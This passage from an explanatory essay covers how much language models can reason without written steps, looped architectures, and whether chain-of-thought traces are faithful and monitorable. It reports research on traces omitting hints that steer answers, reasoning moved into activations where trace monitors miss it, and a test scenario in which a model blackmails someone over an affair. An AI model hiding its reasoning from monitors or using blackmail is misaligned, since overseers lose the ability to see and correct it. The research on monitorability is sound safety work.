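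The models had not simply memorised the answers to GSM8K. When Kurtulush switched to a version with different names and numbers, written steps still added 60 to 65 points. But Kurtulush goes too far in concluding that the architecture causes the pattern. The study relies on a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that applies only to astronomically long prompts. Deng and colleagues also taught GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps by changing only how they trained it, so training can limit a model long before its architecture does. Kurtulush acknowledges that written steps also add computation, and that the high scores on knowledge tests may partly reflect questions the models saw in pretraining.

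### Three minutes of human work

The best models of 2026 can do much more without written steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026) covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from reasoning in text, and tested them on questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge and software tool use.

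To compare such different tasks, the researchers used the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, on which a model succeeds half the time. They fitted a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model would succeed on two thirds of tasks half as long as its horizon and on one third of tasks twice as long.

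Some of the human times came from existing data and some from small trials, in which people had a calculator, pencil and paper. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts at each question.

GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes and a token horizon of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), and the token horizon doubled every 437 days. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

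Models that can write their reasoning have improved faster. Ward and colleagues compare their trend for models without written steps with an earlier estimate by Kwa and colleagues, who found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks with written reasoning. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 65 over three years, compared with 8 without written steps. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning in text. The trends are based on different kinds of task, so the ratio between their growth rates is only approximate.

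The three-minute figure is easy to misread because a person spends part of that time reading the question and remembering relevant facts, which a model can do in parallel. The calculator also makes some tasks look short. A person with a calculator can multiply two four-digit numbers in a few seconds, but GPT-5.5 needed an unusual amount of computation, by the standards of earlier models, to do it without written steps. To write 1,500 tokens, o3-mini runs through its layers 1,500 times in sequence, while GPT-5.5 answered many of the same questions after only a few runs. Either most of o3-mini's tokens weren't necessary steps, or GPT-5.5 reached the answers in a different way.

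Readers of the study pointed out that its main analysis used mostly short answers and included only one kind of task that took people longer than half an hour. That may explain an odd result for Claude Opus 4.7, which did well on tasks that take people under a minute or about an hour, but poorly on those that take about five minutes. The researchers replied that including longer tasks, or leaving out any one benchmark, made little difference to the trend. When they used only questions with measured human times, the estimated doubling time was 349 days, with a confidence interval from 166 to 1,883 days. Ability without written steps is clearly growing, but the rate is very uncertain.

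The average also hides large differences between tasks. One reader reported that GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably count down from a number below 100 while replacing multiples of seven with another word, a task most adults could do in a few minutes.

### Chaining facts from memory

Ward and colleagues built on work by Greenblatt, who had also tested whether models can chain facts they know. One question asks for the motto of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium.

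| What the model must look up | Result |
|---|---|
| The atomic number of selenium | 34 |
| The 34th state | Kansas |
| The motto of Kansas | *Ad astra per aspera* |

Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. Greenblatt chose facts that were unlikely to appear in the same combination in the models' training data, and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include the benefit of filler text, a count from 1 to 300 after the question.

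| Model | Two lookups | Three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four lookups. Claude Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5. The Gemini scores are a little less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to steer it into answering immediately, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

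These results contradict a January 2023 prediction by Leo Gao, who expected language models to keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought and proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro got this right in 80% of its attempts with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 was wrong every time. The extra lookup from a number to an element made the question much harder for both models.

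Chaining lookups doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Greenblatt also put the needed facts into the prompt as tables, so the model only had to look up each result in the next table. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes with two or three lookups and got more than 75% right with four. It could therefore follow a chain of dependent lookups in its layers, but had trouble when it had to recall the facts from its own parameters.

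The order of the layers may be one reason. If the layers that supply the motto of Kansas come before the layer in which "Kansas" first appears, the model can't look up the motto in the same pass. Facts in the prompt avoid this problem because attention heads in later layers can still read them. Greenblatt also found that models are better at adding several recalled numbers than at chaining the same number of lookups, which fits this explanation because models can recall the numbers for a sum in parallel. The advantage was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, though, so layer order is probably not the only reason.

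How a model learned a fact also affects whether it can combine that fact with another without written steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a natural one. A procedure that worked on any stored fact would have handled both cases. Pretraining, unlike brief fine-tuning, may store well-known facts in several places in the network, which would make it more likely that one copy is in a layer late enough for the second lookup.

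### What better pretraining adds

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links models' growing ability to reason without written steps to pretraining. It found that models with lower *perplexity* before fine-tuning reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also help.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁, …, *w*_N, it is

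exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the ability of their fine-tuned versions to work without written steps. According to the post, changing the architecture can raise this ability beyond what lower perplexity brings.

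The link with perplexity plausibly arises because most human text leaves out intermediate steps. An article may give the total of a column of figures without the addition, or mention the 34th state without naming it until later. To predict the next token in such places, a network has to do the missing work in its layers, so pretraining is practice at answering without written steps. However, predicting text well also takes much factual knowledge and many narrow rules, so we can't tell from lower perplexity which of these improved.

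### Running the same layers twice

Recurrent depth is the architectural change that has attracted the most attention. In September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used it. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI applied the method to only part of the model's architecture, and that OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use.

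In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also gave a rough limit on the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, putting it "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. The September accounts leave out which layers Astra repeats and how often, so an open model is a better guide to how the method works.

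Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026 with 22 layers. A token's vector goes through all 22 layers, then returns to the first and goes through them again. The second round applies the same parameters to a vector that the first round has already changed. The model therefore does 44 layers' worth of serial computation with the parameters of 22, though this takes about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer network. Nanbeige's developers found that a third round improved the model, but not by enough to justify the extra computation.

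More generally, if a model has *D* layers and runs *L* of them *R* times, its depth is

*D* + (*R* − 1)*L*.

Nanbeige's depth is 22 + 22 = 44. A 100-layer model that ran 30 of its layers three times would have a depth of 160, less than twice the original 100.

The number of rounds can vary. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a design Raschka also describes, a trained component sets how many rounds each token gets, so harder tokens receive more computation. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) treats extra rounds as an alternative to extra tokens. When the number of rounds can vary, one forward pass is no longer a small, fixed number of serial steps, and two answers without written working may have taken very different amounts of computation. If the number of rounds could grow with the input, the theoretical limits would change too, as *A Little Depth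 Goes a Long Way* proved for state tracking.

The depth also depends on what later tokens can read. In Nanbeige, each round has its own store of vectors for later tokens to read. The first round at a new token reads only what earlier tokens stored in their first round, so the depth stays at 44 however long the text is. If the first round could instead read what earlier tokens stored in their second round, each token could continue from the finished computation of the one before, and the depth would grow with every token, even if the tokens were dots. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one store between the rounds, but Raschka reports that the model did worse.

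Counting layers is therefore not enough to compare designs. Redwood Research has proposed counting the serial steps between points where the computation passes through natural language. This count is much higher for designs that carry hidden states forward through a whole text than for models that must write out their results in words.

It is harder to say how much looping contributes to Astra's abilities. In an informal outside test in which Astra used no reasoning tokens, its 50% success horizon was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The effect of depth varies with the task. When each step needs the previous step's result and there is no shortcut, doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps. On such tasks, depth alone probably would not explain a sevenfold gain if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.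 When a network can merge neighbouring steps in rounds, as with the shuffles, doubling the number of rounds squares the length it can handle. The gain over GPT-4 could therefore come from a modest increase in depth, from better training at the same depth, or from both.

Shorter traces are also weak evidence that looping has moved reasoning into the layers. Raschka suggests that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. In OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody attributed that difference to hidden reasoning in Sol.

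### Memory, heuristics or internal procedures

A model that gets better at answering immediately may have memorised more, acquired more heuristics, or learned to carry out longer procedures in its layers.

Memorised answers can't explain most of the progress. Greenblatt's filler tests used newly generated arithmetic problems, and Opus 4.5 did far better on them than GPT-4 even without filler. But memorised components may have contributed. A model that has learned more products of two-digit numbers has fewer steps to carry out, and a model whose training data often describes Kansas as the 34th state can treat two lookups almost as one. Greenblatt tried to avoid such familiar pairs, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

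Heuristics and procedures should produce different errors. A procedure with limited depth should work about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar content, then fail when a problem has more dependent steps than the available layers can handle. Heuristics should work better on familiar content, however many steps the problem has. The evidence so far is mixed. Qwen-2.5-32B's sudden drop after three steps on GSM8K looks like a depth limit. But Gemini 3 Pro found the motto for selenium and failed on the same question about rhodium, whose atomic number, 45, leads to Utah and the motto "Industry". Both questions require the same number of lookups, so the difference must come from how readily the model can recall or combine these facts.

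Changing the model's internal representations would be a more decisive test. If a model goes from selenium to 34 to Kansas, replacing its representation of 34 with that of 35 should make it answer with the motto of West Virginia, the 35th state. If it relies on a direct association between selenium, states and mottos, the replacement should have little effect or produce a muddled answer. Brauer and colleagues' transplants at the dots were a similar test, but they rarely produced the other problem's answer. Only the companies behind GPT-5.5 and Astra have the access needed to run such experiments on them.

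Looped models offer another test because they run the same layers more than once, which adds serial computation without adding parameters to store facts or rules. On the second pass, a lookup in an early layer can use a result that first appeared in a late one. If chained lookups are hard because of the layer order, looping should help with them much more than with single facts. An equal improvement on both would suggest that the extra computation mainly makes recall more reliable. Researchers could compare small open models with and without loops, keeping the training data and number of parameters the same. Astra is a poor subject for this test because it probably differs from earlier OpenAI models in much more than its loops.

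## Explaining a reasoning model at two levels

A full explanation of how a network produces one token is already long, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on one problem. If the chain of thought is a readable procedure, we may be able to shorten the explanation by explaining the procedure and treating each step as a black box, which we test but don't open. If we do open it, we only have to do so once, because the same network computes every step.

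The upper level of such an explanation covers the step choice and the written state. The lower level covers the step function.

### The accounting for column addition

For column addition, the upper level is a short loop:

1. Start at the rightmost column with a carry of 0.
2. Look up the two digits and the carry in a table, then write the resulting digit and the new carry.
3. Move one column to the left and repeat. When no columns remain, write the last carry if it is 1.

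The table has 200 entries. Here is how many we would need with and without the loop:

| Digits in each number | One table of whole sums | A separate table for each column | A loop and one shared table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 1,500 | 200 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 19,900 | 200 |

(The rightmost column never receives a carry, so its own table needs only 100 entries.) If *L*(loop) and *L*(step) are the lengths of the two descriptions, the whole explanation has length

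*L*(loop) + *L*(step),

however many digits the numbers have. Without a shared step, it would grow roughly as *n* · *L*(step).

However, the full explanation is never shorter than the explanation of a single step. The loop lets us describe a messy step only once, but it doesn't simplify the step. Describing the step's internals can even make the explanation longer. Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B, so a list with one line per neuron would be sixteen times as long as the table for one column of digits. Those neurons handle numbers of up to three digits, for which a complete table would have hundreds of thousands of entries, so the neurons are the shorter description in that case. For one column of digits, it may be better to use the table and leave out the neurons.

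### From one step to a whole trace

A similar simplification applies to guarantees. Suppose a model works on 1,000 problems of 50 steps each, and at each step it makes its first error on at most one problem. Then it makes errors on at most 50 problems, so it gets at least 950 right.

In general, let *e* be the highest probability with which any step fails on the states that the model actually reaches. A trace with an error has exactly one first error, so we can add up the possibilities:

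P(some step fails) = Σ P(step *t* is the first to fail) ≤ *ne*.

All *n* steps therefore succeed with probability at least

1 − *ne*.

Unlike the *p*ⁿ formula for long procedures, this bound doesn't assume that errors are independent. With one error per thousand steps, it guarantees at least 90% success over 100 steps, where *p*ⁿ gives 90.5%. Over the 1,023 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, *ne* is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

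The words "states that the model actually reaches" matter because different problems lead to different states. A model could get 199 of the 200 entries right but always fail on 9, 0 and a carry of 1. This combination comes up in at most one column in 200 in random sums, so the model would get at least 96% of random eight-digit sums right. But it comes up in seven of the eight columns of 99,999,999 + 1, so the model would always get that sum wrong.

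Testing also gives only an estimate of *e*. If *N* independently sampled steps contain no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*N*. A 99% chance of getting 1,000 steps right requires an error rate of at most one in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, we would need about 300,000 sampled steps without a mistake. If we could instead prove that the model gets all 200 entries right whatever else is in the text, and that it never loses its place, then *e* would be 0 and the model would correctly add numbers of any length.

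### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how a network works to prove facts about its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. A proof here is a calculation on the model's parameters that gives a lower bound on its accuracy.

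| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the paths through the network separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use everything known about the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a gap in understanding lowers the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher when the explanation fitted the network better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for measuring both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

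The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Written steps might help with this, because writing a token removes most small errors, so a proof could deal with a few forward passes at a time. But later passes can also use the activations of earlier ones, so the text doesn't fully separate the computation in one step from the next. The networks in these proofs are far simpler than any reasoning model.

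The two-level explanation holds for a real trace only if the step is reliable and works the same way each time, the answer depends on the written state, and we can describe how the model chooses its steps. A program doing column addition meets all of these conditions, but a language model may not.

### Whether later steps use earlier ones

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using sums of three-digit numbers. The model adds 111 and 435 by writing 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a number, for example replacing the 511 at the start of the second sum with 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641.

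On average, the model used the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it did so just half the time. In another experiment, the model continued freely after an altered step. In a sample of 60 results, it pointed out the error and corrected it in 73%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, sometimes through roundabout steps such as adding 500 and subtracting 325.

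The model sometimes used what it had written and sometimes didn't, even though the steps were the same apart from the numbers. By itself, this would count against the two-level explanation, but the edit also changed how the model worked. For one of the steps, the model normally followed the altered number 21% of the time. This rose to 73% when Kang and colleagues forced it to use attention patterns from unedited traces, but was 15% with patterns from other edited traces. The model apparently detects the inconsistency and moves its attention elsewhere, so it may depend on its written numbers much more in ordinary traces than in edited ones. The model may also be able to do three-digit addition without any steps.

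Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional office scenario in which a model learns of an affair and may use it for blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Edits that a model would not have made can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much its text matters.

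A broader survey of steps comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the model there, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

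score = ½ ( |Δ(earlier steps intact)| + |Δ(earlier steps changed)| ).

On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and over 30% of the much larger Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in the model on which this was tested. If that holds generally, an explanation of an answer can skip much of the trace. But a reader can't tell which steps to skip, because some low-scoring steps looked like careful checks, and high- and low-scoring steps alternate throughout a trace.

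### Which sentences steer a trace

Stopping a model partway through its reasoning and asking for its answer can miss the importance of a plan. The plan may determine everything that follows but have no effect on an immediate answer, because the model hasn't carried it out yet.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 20 traces on ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. They kept only replacements *T* that differed in meaning, then compared the final answers:

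importance(*S*) = D[ P(answer | *T* in place of *S*) ‖ P(answer | *S*) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while the other 6s need four each. The model starts with a shortcut, counting four binary digits for every base-16 digit, which suggests 20. Over sentences 6 to 12, the chance that the model will end up with the right answer falls. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The researchers would miss the importance of sentence 13 if they forced the model to answer right after it.

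Across the traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation, even though calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. The answer can still depend on the calculations, because replacing a calculation changes nothing if the model would do the same sum anyway. Resampling shows where a trace could have gone differently, which depends mostly on which step the model chooses to take.

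Bogdan and colleagues tested which earlier sentences each sentence depends on by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions changed in each later one. In the binary problem, this linked the decision to check the answer of 20 to the later discovery that 19 and 20 conflict, and that discovery to the explanation of the conflict. The measure correlated positively with resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in conditions that don't occur in normal use.

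Attention patterns are consistent with this account. Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used such heads to find influential sentences in a smaller model, many of which also concerned planning or self-reflection. This evidence comes from small distilled models, though, and a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it gets.

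In the blackmail experiments, Macar and colleagues found that an idea they removed often reappeared a few sentences later, so they kept removing it until it stopped reappearing. Plans were hard to remove, and removing them noticeably changed the outcome. Statements about self-preservation, which a reader of the trace would probably have picked as the motive, were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome.

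### What a trace leaves out

A trace is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* with 12 open reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend on how the traces are classified, since three methods applied to the same traces gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. Using a keyword search, Young also found that models mentioned hints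 in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. A published summary may therefore leave out what the raw trace contains.

Training for reasoning seems to help. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models described a cue's influence much more reliably than other models did. Barez and colleagues quote the paper's figures as 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The problem also arises without planted hints. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models can give the same answer to two questions that contradict each other and justify it with different reasoning each time.

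Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model. They want an explanation to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include every relevant cause, and traces fail all three requirements. For example, a model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without comment. The researchers think the underlying reason is that a transformer computes along many parallel paths, while a text can describe only one thing after another. They also found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models.

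Part of this case doesn't affect a two-level explanation. If a model recalls the answer to 24 ÷ 3 and describes long division, it has described that step wrongly, but the upper level only requires it to write 8 and use it. Barez and colleagues themselves distinguish a *causal* trace, in which changing the steps changes the answer, from a faithful one, which also leaves nothing out. The loop and the table require only a causal trace. The hints are a bigger problem for the explanation because they influence the answer without appearing in the written state.

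Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being misleading. When they sampled 16 traces per question from Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But the chance of at least one mention rises with more samples whenever mentions are possible at all, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. The chance hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata. Their better argument is that a hint can act through the text even if the text never names it.

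Macar and colleagues showed how a hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. They gave a model 40 questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and chose traces that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they moved the first few sentences of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. The researchers call this *nudged* reasoning. The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Later steps inherit the bias because they depend on the text those choices produced, but the text doesn't include the reason for the choices.

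### When a task forces the model to write

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in effect reply to the sceptics in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Most hint experiments use questions that a model could answer without written steps. A hard enough task requires those steps, because a model with a fixed number of layers has to pass any sufficiently long series of dependent steps through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally read this text, because models learn to write from human language.

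They don't claim that such a trace is complete. A model could write down harmless reasoning and do the rest in its activations. Recurrent depth or further progress without written steps would weaken the argument. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this progress already casts doubt on the future of monitoring models through their traces, but also that training can make traces more informative.

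Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the reply directly. They gave open models hard problems, including medical diagnoses, and kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without written steps. Then they removed one fact about the patient and measured how often the model still gave that answer. If *p*₁ is the rate with the fact and *p*₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least

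(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the answers. With rates of 50% and 40%, for example, it influenced at least a fifth of them, so at least a fifth of the traces should mention it. In the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and another clinical attribute at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either as a reason.

A model may need written steps for one part of a problem and not for another. Bürger and colleagues say a model might have to convert laboratory values into other units in writing, then account for the patient's age in a single forward pass. They expect traces to be reliable about an influence like age only when the model needs many consecutive passes to work out that influence.

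If a step depends on something outside the written state, the table needs another input. One hidden yes-or-no influence would double the table from 200 entries to 400, and ten would expand it to more than 200,000. Korbak and colleagues are probably right that on a hard task, some of the computation happens in the text. But the explanation will be short only if the step depends on little else.

### When most of the complexity is in the choice

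In column addition, the loop determines every choice, so the table is nearly all of the explanation. On a competition problem, most of the explanation may instead be how the model chooses its steps. The calculations in the binary problem are routine for the model, and the hard part was doubting a plausible shortcut and trying another method. The experiments that steered base models towards the kinds of steps a trained model takes also suggest that much of what reinforcement learning adds is in how the model chooses steps.

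These choices are easy to record. Bogdan and colleagues sort sentences into eight types, which takes three bits per sentence, so an average trace of 144 sentences needs at most 432 bits. To explain the choices, we would need a rule that predicts the next one from the problem and the text so far. The sentence types are also coarse, since "makes a plan" covers both good and bad plans. If the rule is a collection of heuristics that differ between geometry, number theory and programming, the upper level could be as long as a description of the network, and the two-level explanation would save little.

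The guarantee is also harder to apply, because measuring *e* requires knowing when a step is wrong. Column addition has one right next step, but an open problem may have many, and a sentence can be true without helping to solve the problem. We could call a step wrong if the model rarely solves the problem after taking it. Measuring this by resampling, at 100 continuations per sentence, takes over 14,000 continuations for an average trace.

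Even if a trace doesn't faithfully show how the model found its answer, a proof in it that passes a line-by-line check still explains why the answer is right. For this purpose, the trace only has to be sound and complete as an argument.

This doesn't help when no such check exists and we want to understand the choice itself. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning, and a remark that the applicant is overqualified may look reasonable on its own. The bias was in how often the model made each remark. Comparing Black women with White men, the researchers estimated that differences in which remarks appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on decisions, although the result was statistically significant for only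 five of the eight résumés. They found this pattern by comparing hundreds of traces for each résumé, without explaining how the network chose any single sentence.
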